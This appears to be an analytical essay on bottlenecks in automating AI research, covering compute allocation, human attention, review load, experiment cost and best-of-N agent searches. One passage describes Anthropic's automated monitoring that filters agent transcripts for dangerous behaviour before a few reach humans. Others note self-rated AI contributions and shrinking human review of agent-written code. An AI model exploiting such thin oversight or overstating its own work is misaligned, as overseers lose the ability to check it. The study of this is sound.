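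A restriction at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that chips are scarce in this sense. OpenAI limited work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, so giving more of them to one person would probably have delayed someone else's experiments.

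The example applies to the number of experiments, not their size. One researcher could use ten thousand chips on a single run with or without agents. Agents could help prepare such a run, but they wouldn't give the researcher a new reason to ask for more chips.

### The limit moves to human attention

Few people could think properly about 20 experiments a day. A researcher has to choose each one, read the result and decide whether to go on. Suppose this work takes half an hour of the original four hours. Agents reduce the other three and a half hours to 21 minutes, so each experiment takes 51 minutes of the researcher's time, which allows about nine a day. If coding took no time, the number would rise only to 16.

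In a comment on his post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman allowed that excellent choices of experiments could partly make up for slow steps elsewhere. This is also a reason to have the best people choose the experiments. When a researcher can start only nine or 16 a day, choosing them well matters more.

The number of agents that one person can direct depends on how long each agent can work without help. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a test of this in the thread under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He would give an AI system his documents on a research project and see whether it could carry out the project and write up the results with only one 20-minute chat with him each day. A person who did nothing else for eight hours a day could direct 24 such projects. Lambert estimates that some people can keep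 30 or 40 agents busy, which would leave 12 to 16 minutes for each agent in the same eight hours.

The optimist expected agents to need less and less of this attention, because they would be very fast engineers and acceptable at deciding what to try next. An agent can notice that a run has crashed or that a setting is obviously wrong without a top researcher's taste, but it needs good judgement to recognise that a whole line of work has become a dead end.

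Someone has to stop such work, and a delay costs more when the experiment is larger. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, an agent that wastes eight H100s for 16 hours overnight costs the company about $300. With 2,000 chips, it would cost about $77,000. A researcher with many agents should therefore watch the large experiments and leave most of the small ones alone.

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, which The Decoder summarised, people keep control of the direction of research while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each employee would then direct the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 workers, which leaves between about 29 seconds and just under five minutes for each worker in an eight-hour day. Nobody can supervise research properly in 29 seconds a day, so agents would have to direct and check most of the other agents, and people would have to trust them with many choices about what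 to try.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies published figures in September 2026 on how they use agents in research. Each measured its own use and has an interest in appearing ahead, although they describe the figures as preliminary or as a prototype.

OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The August figure equals about one agent running around the clock for each person at work, which is still far from a large group of agents per person.

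But use varied widely around the average. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, roughly 12 times as much. The thread's fifty agents would cost about $1,100 a day, so the heavier user used about as much as six such groups. This fits the prediction that agents make the distribution of compute less equal. The support is weak, though, because OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the heaviest users may not be the best researchers. The figures also cover only inference compute, while the prediction is mainly about chips for experiments.

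The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose during 2026, and in August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of agents, but OpenAI's chip supply had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents wrote, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew noticeably. The planning figure probably understates agents' contribution to decisions, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code to carry it out. As agents gave more technical help, several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall,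 and one stopped holding them. The agents freed the attention of the experts who had been answering questions as well as the researchers asking them.

OpenAI's most direct evidence about attention is that, over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An intervention might be one sentence or an hour of debugging, so a company can't use the figure to work out how many agents each person can direct. But it does show that a researcher who starts several such tasks in the morning can't expect to ignore them until evening.

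Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. This level is AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so more than 64% was at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction.

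Claude produced the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model could easily overrate its own share of the work, or miss decisions that people made in conversation and never wrote down. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to check its key figures.

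About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At the thread's prices, that many agents would cost about $250 million a year, even if each were active only a quarter of the time. People can't read everything the agents do, so automated systems decide what reaches a human. One of these systems flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 50 of them (one in 2,000) go to people. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, not poor research, but a company that wanted people to see only the most important experimental results would need a similar filter.

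The research also depends on people to review code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

It is less clear how long people will remain better at setting directions. In an Anthropic study of 129 cases, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time. But as Tom's Hardware pointed out, Anthropic had chosen those cases because the human's decision left room for improvement. The result suggests that a model could usefully check a researcher's choices, but it is weak evidence that a model would make better choices over a whole project.

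### Review at a software company

The most detailed evidence on review comes from outside AI research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to complete twice as many pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. Developers had no spending limit for AI tools.

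The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this growth may have had causes other than AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer adopted the tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

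Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore had more work but didn't read more carefully. After adjusting for size, changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than other changes by the same developer in the same month.

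This looks like the bottleneck that the mixed view predicts, but the company relieved it by letting people review less. The researchers found no rise in follow-up fixes or in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. They caution that these measures miss many defects and problems that appear slowly. If the code was as good as before, much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, and human attention would be less of a limit than it seems.

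The study supports the claim about unequal compute less well. Adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary developers, 42% for senior ones and 38% for those at the highest engineering grade, but He and colleagues found no significant differences between the grades. If agents raise everyone's output by the same proportion, the best people gain more in absolute terms, but the ratio of their output to their colleagues' stays the same. But seniority is a poor measure of research taste, and only 16 developers were in the highest grade.

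The results may not apply directly to AI research. The researchers counted pull requests but didn't measure the value of the changes. The developers also weren't competing for chips to train models, so the study can't show whether attention or compute would run out first. Reviewing ordinary software is also easier in one respect, because the company can often undo a bad change within days. A research team that accepts a false result may build months of larger experiments on it, and agents still do poorly on open-ended research, where no automatic test would catch the mistake.

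*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers code closer to AI research, from more than 2,000 open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and that share hardly changed after coding agents appeared. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each person contributed.

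The difference was much larger for people who run fleets of agents. Other people reviewed less than 30% of their pull requests. This group already had less review than most in early 2024, when the rate was about 50% and the researchers could not yet detect any AI-written changes. Some of its members may be trusted experts whose code needs less checking, and the mixed view would give such people the most agents and chips. A company that follows this view would then have the least outside review of the work that uses the most compute.

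## How the cost and scale of experiments change the answer

An AI experiment can cost $2 for the five-minute test in nanochat or $44 million for a three-month run on ten thousand chips. Agents cost less than top researchers, but a smaller share of their ideas work. The more each experiment costs, the more the quality of ideas matters relative to the cost of labour.

### The price at which the answer changes

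Suppose a company tests every idea once. On average, one real improvement then costs

(labour cost per idea + cost of testing it) / hit rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's idea costs $100 in labour and works 1% of the time, while a top researcher's idea costs $10,000 and works 10% of the time. If testing an idea costs *T* dollars, an improvement costs on average (100 + *T*) / 0.01 with agents and (10,000 + *T*) / 0.1 with researchers. The two costs are equal when *T* is $1,000, and agents are cheaper below that.

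| Cost of one test | Cost per improvement, agents | Cost per improvement, top researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $10,200 | $100,020 |
| $100 | $20,000 | $101,000 |
| $1,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| $10,000 | $1.01 million | $200,000 |
| $1 million | $100 million | $10.1 million |

At $2.40 per GPU-hour, $1,000 pays for eight H100s for about 52 hours. Even if the agents' labour were free, the break-even price would rise only from $1,000 to about $1,100. But it would rise to about $2,400 if their hit rate rose from 1% to 2%, and to $9,800 if the hit rate reached 5%. A company that wants to use agents for larger experiments should therefore care more about the quality of the agents' ideas than about the price of tokens.

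If the company counts only GPU time, salaries drop out of the formula. When tests are the same size, the side with the higher hit rate always uses less GPU time per improvement. In this example the agents use ten times as much as the top researchers, even without counting the GPUs that run the agents themselves. But top researchers can produce only so many ideas. A researcher who costs $400,000 a year, at $10,000 an idea, produces 40 ideas a year. If the company has GPUs left after testing all of the researchers' ideas, it can still gain by giving the rest to agents.

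In practice, companies repeat successful tests on larger models. Suppose the first test costs $100 and repeating a successful one on a larger model costs $10,000. For each idea that reaches the larger model, the company spends $30,000 with agents and $111,000 with researchers. Agents are still cheaper even though the larger test costs ten times the break-even price, because the company pays for it only after a success.

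This advantage disappears if small tests are misleading. If only one in ten of the agents' successes also helped the larger model, each lasting improvement would cost $300,000, compared with $200,000 for researchers who skipped the small test and tried every idea on the larger model. Ideas that would have helped a large model can also fail small tests, and running more small tests would not recover them.

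### How much compute past discoveries used

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed for discoveries that later proved useful. He listed 36 innovations used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, he read the original publication, added up the computing operations in its experiments and noted how fast the hardware was.

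About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and the researchers could check them without training whole models.

One of the 36 is the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Its inventors used a machine with eight P100 chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the experiments they reported. An H100, a much newer chip, could do the same computation in about 28 hours at 40% of its peak speed. At $2.40 an hour, that would cost $67. This total is far below the break-even price in the illustration.

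Some discoveries take little total computation but still need many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of one model over many chips, took almost no operations to develop, but its developers used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. An agent with a single chip couldn't have tested it properly.

Compute requirements are also rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew 2.53-fold a year and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold. Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the median innovation of this kind to need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s in 2028. On the same assumptions as before, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.7 million. But part of the growth may have happened because researchers had more chips to use, and they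 might have managed with fewer.

The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, which matter a lot when most ideas fail, and often leaves out later work showing that an innovation helped larger models. It therefore shows that researchers could often find and publish a useful idea with little compute, but not that they could have known at the time how useful it would be to a frontier company. Barnett also counted every innovation equally, so his half could account for most of the total gain or very little of it.

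### Improvements that grow with scale

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) argued that the largest gains had come from ideas that need a lot of compute. He calls an advance compute-independent if it helps at both small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a great deal but does little for small ones or even harms them.

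Josephson measured gains by how much compute they save, so a 2× gain means that a model reaches the same performance with half the compute. On a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), three compute-independent advances together gave about 3.5×. He estimated the gains from compute-dependent advances at 10–50× or more and suggested that they accounted for perhaps 99% of the total historical effect. If so, a swarm that runs only small tests would miss the kind of advance that has produced most of the gains.

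His team's own experiments support a weaker conclusion. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained models at two small sizes. The compute-dependent advances hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. This fits the expectation that these advances help more at larger sizes, but the experiments never reached a size at which they gave a large gain. The 10–50× figures come from earlier publications.

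The Transformer, their most important example, already showed a large gain at small scale. The basic version matched or beat earlier translation systems with about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the best earlier system had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, more than 20 times as much. Today that Transformer run would take one H100 about 2.3 hours and cost less than $6. Sanderson and colleagues call an advance "compute-dependent" if its greatest benefits come at large scale, and they acknowledge that researchers may often first find such advances in small experiments.

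Multi-query attention is a better example of an idea that a small test would miss. It reduces the memory a model needs, but its developers introduced it in 2019 on small models that already had enough memory. The team estimated that it gave no training gain, yet it became important as models grew. An agent that looked only at the test score would have rejected it, although anyone could have calculated the memory saving without training a large model.

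Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also noted that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer experiments worldwide were at frontier scale. Josephson called this a fair point but replied that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal compute-dependent effects.

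Both could be right, and the experiments could still be too expensive for unreliable agents. An experiment that uses a hundred H100s for a week costs about $40,000. At that price, the agents in the illustration would spend about $4 million per improvement and the researchers about $500,000.

### How much of the gain small tests would have shown

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took modern features out of a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same test loss. Most features improved efficiency by less than 2×.

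They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9× gain at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. This supports Ruthenis's point about combining techniques, since agents that test each idea alone could greatly overestimate the combined gain from their discoveries. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better training data, still brought the total to less than 100×.

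The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the amount of compute that developers used in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
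| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× |
| Other changes, whose gains hardly depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The gains multiply, so the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and the better balance make up 88% of the total.

The 2023 estimate is a very long extrapolation. It is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, while Epoch AI pointed out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, a difference of more than 100,000 times. The largest Transformer in these experiments had about 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far less effort finding good settings for large LSTMs than for large Transformers, so poor settings could explain part of the gap.

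Better data could instead explain much of the progress. Epoch AI noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need larger runs. Small experiments can find better data in at least some cases, as the change of dataset in nanochat showed. But the benefits of better data might also depend on scale.

Even if the extrapolation is right, small tests would still have ranked the Transformer well above the other changes, though they would have greatly underestimated its value at large scale. According to Epoch AI, it already had a 6.3× advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can perform in a few seconds. Ruthenis's worry that a great technique might look like just another small gain therefore doesn't apply in this case. A team could also have tested the Transformer at several small sizes and seen its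 advantage grow.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but would make large ones better. Their study can't show how common these algorithms are, because it covers only algorithms that researchers had already adopted.

Small experiments can mislead, as research on how to balance model size and training text shows. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using extra compute mainly to train larger models, with a smaller increase in training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow at the same rate. Later work attributed the 2020 result partly to the small size of the models and partly to how the OpenAI researchers had counted parameters and set the training schedule, so more careful small experiments might have avoided some of the error. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed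 the 2020 advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 scale, although they don't know how many developers followed it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scales as conclusively established, but these experiments are too small to justify that certainty. The paper does describe a useful extreme case, in which a better algorithm increases a model's abilities only if the company has enough training compute to use it. Agents could then keep finding better algorithms that wouldn't improve the company's models until it had enough compute for larger training runs.

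### Improvements that shrink with scale

A small test can also make an idea look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives included Muon, which became known through the nanoGPT speedrun. These alternatives trained the smallest models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but the largest only 1.1 times as fast.

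Developers of new optimisers had often claimed to double the speed of training. Wen and colleagues found that many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely used set-up, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. An agent that carefully tunes its own idea but not the standard method it is compared with would make the same mistake.

The ranking of two optimisers could also change during training, so stopping runs that look weak early on to save compute can give the wrong result.

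In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation for the shrinking gains. They worked out how the learning rate and another setting should change as a model grows. When they followed these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they scaled the settings incorrectly.

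An idea that seems to fail on a large model may therefore only have been tested with the wrong settings. Developers have used Muon to train models with about a trillion parameters, but neither comparison tested a model larger than 1.4 billion, so they can't show whether the gain at frontier scale is closer to 1.1× or 1.4×.

Such gains are hard to measure because loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly bad setting can easily hide a useful idea or make a useless one look good.

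Agents could help with much of this work, such as tuning every method fairly on small models. But companies can't afford to repeat the search for good settings on their largest models, so they need rules to predict them. Qiu and colleagues derived their rules partly from mathematical theory. One good rule like this could save a company more chip time than many separate searches would.

### Could small models have led to reasoning models?

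*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 LessWrong post, imagines companies with different amounts of labour. Comments under it discuss what happens when a technique needs a capable model. The post's author doubted that compute would be a strong bottleneck, partly because the compute for AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system.

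A commenter replied that the bottleneck might be the number of near-frontier experiments, not total compute. If a company's largest training run grows as fast as its chip supply, the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. In that case, the growth in compute since AlexNet doesn't show what would happen if researchers could run many more of these experiments.

The author found this view somewhat implausible, because it would mean that researchers learn little from experiments much smaller than the frontier but still large. The commenter asked whether many experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced reasoning models, tool use or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. GPT-2 might be too weak for such experiments to show anything, as Ruthenis had argued about reasoning models. Epoch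 AI later made a similar argument about RLHF and reasoning training, adding that researchers could have had the ideas earlier but needed larger models to see whether they worked.

These techniques need a capable model, but testing each idea doesn't necessarily need a large training run. In Si and colleagues' mathematics task, each idea for teaching a model to solve problems ran on a single GPU. That was possible because, by 2026, researchers could start from small models that could already do some mathematics. Someone had to pay to train those models first, but afterwards many people could run cheap experiments on them. The GPT-2 example is therefore good evidence that some discoveries have to wait for better models, but weaker evidence that each experiment must stay expensive.

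The post also suggested that a laboratory could limit its main training run to about 10²⁵ FLOP and develop the best methods for that size. It estimated that this might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If automated researchers made algorithmic progress ten times faster at the smaller size, the laboratory would make up the loss in about five months. The commenter agreed that this was plausible.

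The plan works less well if the most important gains grow with scale. The laboratory would miss some of them, and might choose methods that stopped helping when it later built larger models. It could reduce this risk by occasionally testing its best methods in larger runs.

It might also still need top researchers to choose its experiments. Another commenter guessed that companies usually test a new algorithm with at least a hundredth of the compute planned for the final run, but said they had no first-hand evidence. By this rule, a test for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need at least 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $170,000. That is a thousand times cheaper than a test for a 10²⁸ FLOP run, but still far above the illustration's break-even price of $1,000.

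Better algorithms could eventually make experiments cheap enough to favor the agents. The post describes a future where a company could train a model about as good as GPT-4 with 5 × 10²² FLOP. A test with a hundredth of that compute would cost about $830, so even agents with a 1% hit rate would be slightly cheaper than the researchers. By then, though, the company might want to study techniques that only work on much more capable models.

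The author also objected to the strong form of the bottleneck view. If nothing found on smaller models helped much larger ones, the algorithmic progress made so far would be useless for future AI systems. But developers still use the Transformer and other old methods at far larger scales than researchers first tested them. The commenter who had guessed at the hundredfold rule agreed that gains accumulate, but thought each new one required more resources.

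### What five researchers expected from smaller experiments

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers considered a scenario in which a company replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the employee but 30 times as fast. The company has enough extra chips to run the copies without reducing the compute available for experiments.

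Most of the researchers thought the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. They expected small experiments to benefit more from cheap labour than large ones, because writing the code is usually the most expensive part of a small experiment. This fits the formula, in which cheap labour saves the most when running the experiment costs little. Large experiments also have fewer bugs left to fix, because teams have usually tried the code on smaller models first.

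The interviewers asked how much it would help if the copies figured out when an experiment could be run at a smaller scale. The table compares the answers with the researchers' estimates for fixing bugs and for overall progress. The last column is the time a given amount of progress normally takes, divided by the time each researcher expected it to take with the copies.

| Researcher | Gain from smaller experiments | Gain from having no bugs | Overall speed of AI progress |
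|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 1.5× |
| 2 | More than from having no bugs | 1.5–2× | 3.3× |
| 3 | 10× | 2–5× | 20× |
| 4 | "massively speeds things up" | 2–5× | 10× |
| 5 | 15–20% | 5% | 3× |

The researchers who expected the most from smaller experiments also expected the fastest overall progress. This suggests that differing views on how well small-scale results hold at larger scales are an important reason for their disagreement about progress, although the same people were also more optimistic about fixing bugs. The interviewers spoke to only five people, found through their own professional networks, so the pattern could easily be chance.

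The estimates also apply only to copies that are as good as the employees they replace. Agents whose experiments succeed less often would waste a larger share of the same chip time, so the estimates are probably too optimistic for the large group of unreliable researchers in the LessWrong thread.

One researcher also mentioned RLHF as a technique that experiments on GPT-1 or GPT-2 might not have revealed. Forethought reports that researchers could partly solve this problem by finding the smallest experiment that still gives most of the information. That size depends on the idea. Testing a bug fix might take only a few minutes on one chip, while testing a new way to train reasoning requires a model that can already solve some of the problems.

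## What more parallel attempts buy

A company can often use every improvement that its agents find. Ten small savings in training time may all go into the next model, so twice as many attempts yield roughly twice as many savings, at least until the agents run out of new ideas. In other cases the company needs only the best solution to a single problem, such as the fastest version of a program. It can then use best-of-N, which means making *N* independent attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. The scores come from an automatic check called a verifier. If the verifier is reliable, more attempts always improve the best result on average, but each one adds less than the one before.

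### The best of N attempts

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, which measures how much the attempts vary. Each score then equals *μ* + *σZ*, where *Z* comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of *N* scores is on average

*μ* + *σ* × *a*(*N*),

where *a*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* draws of *Z*. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one draw falls below *z*, the chance that all *N* do is Φ(*z*)^*N*. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

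*a*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*N* − 1) d*z*,

where φ is the density of the bell curve. The integral has no simple solution for most values of *N*, but a rough argument shows how it grows. The largest of *N* draws usually lies near the level *u* that one draw in *N* exceeds. Far out in the tail, the share of draws above *u* falls roughly as e^(−*u*²/2). Setting this share equal to 1/*N* gives *u*²/2 ≈ ln *N*, so

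*a*(*N*) ≈ √(2 ln *N*).

This approximation grows extremely slowly with the number of attempts, and it overestimates the benefit of making many. For 100 attempts it gives 3.03, while the exact value is 2.51. That difference matters a lot when estimating how many weak attempts equal one good one.

| Average advantage of the better attempt | Weak attempts needed, rough formula | Weak attempts needed, exact |
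|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 2 | 4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 7 | 28 |
| 3 standard deviations | 90 | about 440 |
| 4 standard deviations | about 3,000 | about 18,000 |

For the fifty agents in the LessWrong thread, *a*(*N*) is about 2.25. If each agent made one attempt at the same problem, the best attempt would on average be as good as a single attempt by a researcher who is 2.25 standard deviations better than the agents.

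But the researcher may also make several attempts. If the researcher's mean is two standard deviations above the agents' mean and the spread is the same, the expected best of ten attempts is 2 + 1.54 = 3.54 standard deviations above the agents' mean. The agents would need about 3,000 attempts to match that, or 300 for each of the researcher's attempts, compared with 28 when the researcher makes only one.

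The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, but similar models tend to get good or bad results together. If half the variance comes from causes that all the copies share, the gain from picking the best attempt falls to √½, or about 71%, of what the formula gives. It then takes about 260 attempts, not 28, to match a single attempt that is two standard deviations better.

### Heavy tails

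Extreme successes are very rare when outcomes follow a bell curve. Extra attempts help more when outcomes have a heavy tail, meaning a few attempts turn out far better than all the others. Suppose one attempt in *x*² is worth more than *x*, so one in 100 is worth more than 10 and one in 10,000 more than 100. Quadrupling the number of attempts then roughly doubles the value of the best one, however many the company has already made. With a bell curve, going from 100 attempts to 400 adds less than half a standard deviation to the value of the best one.

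The number of agent attempts needed to match a better researcher also differs from what a bell curve would give. If each of the researcher's results is worth twice as much as an agent's, about four times as many agent attempts will match the researcher's best result. This ratio stays close to four when both sides make many more attempts, whereas with a bell curve it keeps rising.

Top researchers might instead differ from agents in how often they have an extreme success. Suppose that one in *x*³ agent attempts is worth more than *x*, while for a top researcher it is one in *x*². The researcher's average attempt would be worth only a third more than an agent's, but agents would need more than 2,200 attempts to match the best of the researcher's 100. A heavy tail, meaning a relatively high chance of extreme success, therefore helps the side with more attempts only if that side's own outcomes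 are heavy-tailed.

AI research probably has a heavy tail, since Gundlach and colleagues estimated a far larger gain from the Transformer than from any other change. Their figures don't show whether weak agents would ever come up with a comparable change.

### One hundred agents in three arrangements

Several studies from 2026 tested how to get the best results from many agents. All of them used automatically scored tasks, and none compared agents with top researchers. They are evidence about work where a program can measure whether one result is better than another, which excludes much of AI research.

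In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of using up to 100 agents on the same problem. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a relatively small 27-billion-parameter model, and 12 tasks from fields such as machine learning, geophysics, structural design and formal mathematics. On nearly every task, each agent had 12 hours, and on most tasks it could check its score as it worked.

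The agents worked alone, in teams of ten, or in one large team. Each team member worked on the whole problem, but members could share notes on a forum and read each other's. Teams had no manager or assigned roles. A team's score was the best score of any member, and the final result was the best score of any team.

Adding more agents that worked alone soon brought little further improvement. The first 20 agents gave 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 gave, depending on the task, and the first 50 gave 81% to 100%. Teams of ten kept improving for longer. With 100 agents in each case, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 individuals on 10 of the 12 tasks.

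| Task | Best of 10 individuals | One team of ten, average | Best of 100 individuals | Best of ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling the points of a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Finding the source of groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
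| Speeding up a GPU program (KDA Chunk Forward) | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Speeding up a GPU program (Kimi-Linear Decode) | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The teams scored 27% higher than the individuals on average across all 12 tasks. More than half of this gain comes from the formal proof, where the teams did almost three times as well. The average gain on the other 11 tasks was about 12%.

The figures for ten teams are also less certain than they look. To estimate the best of *N* runs, Wang and colleagues took every possible group of *N* from the runs they had and averaged the highest scores. If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the expected best of two is 7.1, and the expected best of five is 9, the highest score observed. Wang and colleagues had only 10 or 11 team runs for each task, so the result for ten teams depends heavily on one or two lucky runs.

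Depending on the task, a team member used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as an agent working alone. At the top of that range, ten teams of ten used as many tokens as 220 individuals. The extra compute probably doesn't explain the teams' lead, because going from 100 individuals to 220 would add only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

One team of 100 agents did 8% to 30% worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. On two of the tasks, it also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Agents in a team copy one another, which spreads a good solution quickly but can also stop the search for a better one. In one team of nine working on the groundwater task, six of the other eight agents submitted a teammate's new solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score.

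The case against very large teams is weaker than the case for small ones. Only one or two teams of 100 ran on each task, and their forum's list of posts left out older ones that an agent had already opened. Organising the thousands of notes better might have helped. On the network task, two teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100.

### Quality and numbers in one case

The network task shows why the small teams won. One agent working alone scored 52.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten scored 79.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula for the expected best then gives

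100 individuals: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1

The measured values were 81.5 and 95.1. Picking the best of 100 individuals raised the score by about 30 points, while picking the best of ten teams raised it by only 13 to 16 points from a starting score 27 points higher.

By the same formula, a team of ten does about as well as the best of 54 individuals, and the best of ten teams does as well as the best of about 1,700 individuals. The second number is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates the bell curve far beyond any score an individual reached.

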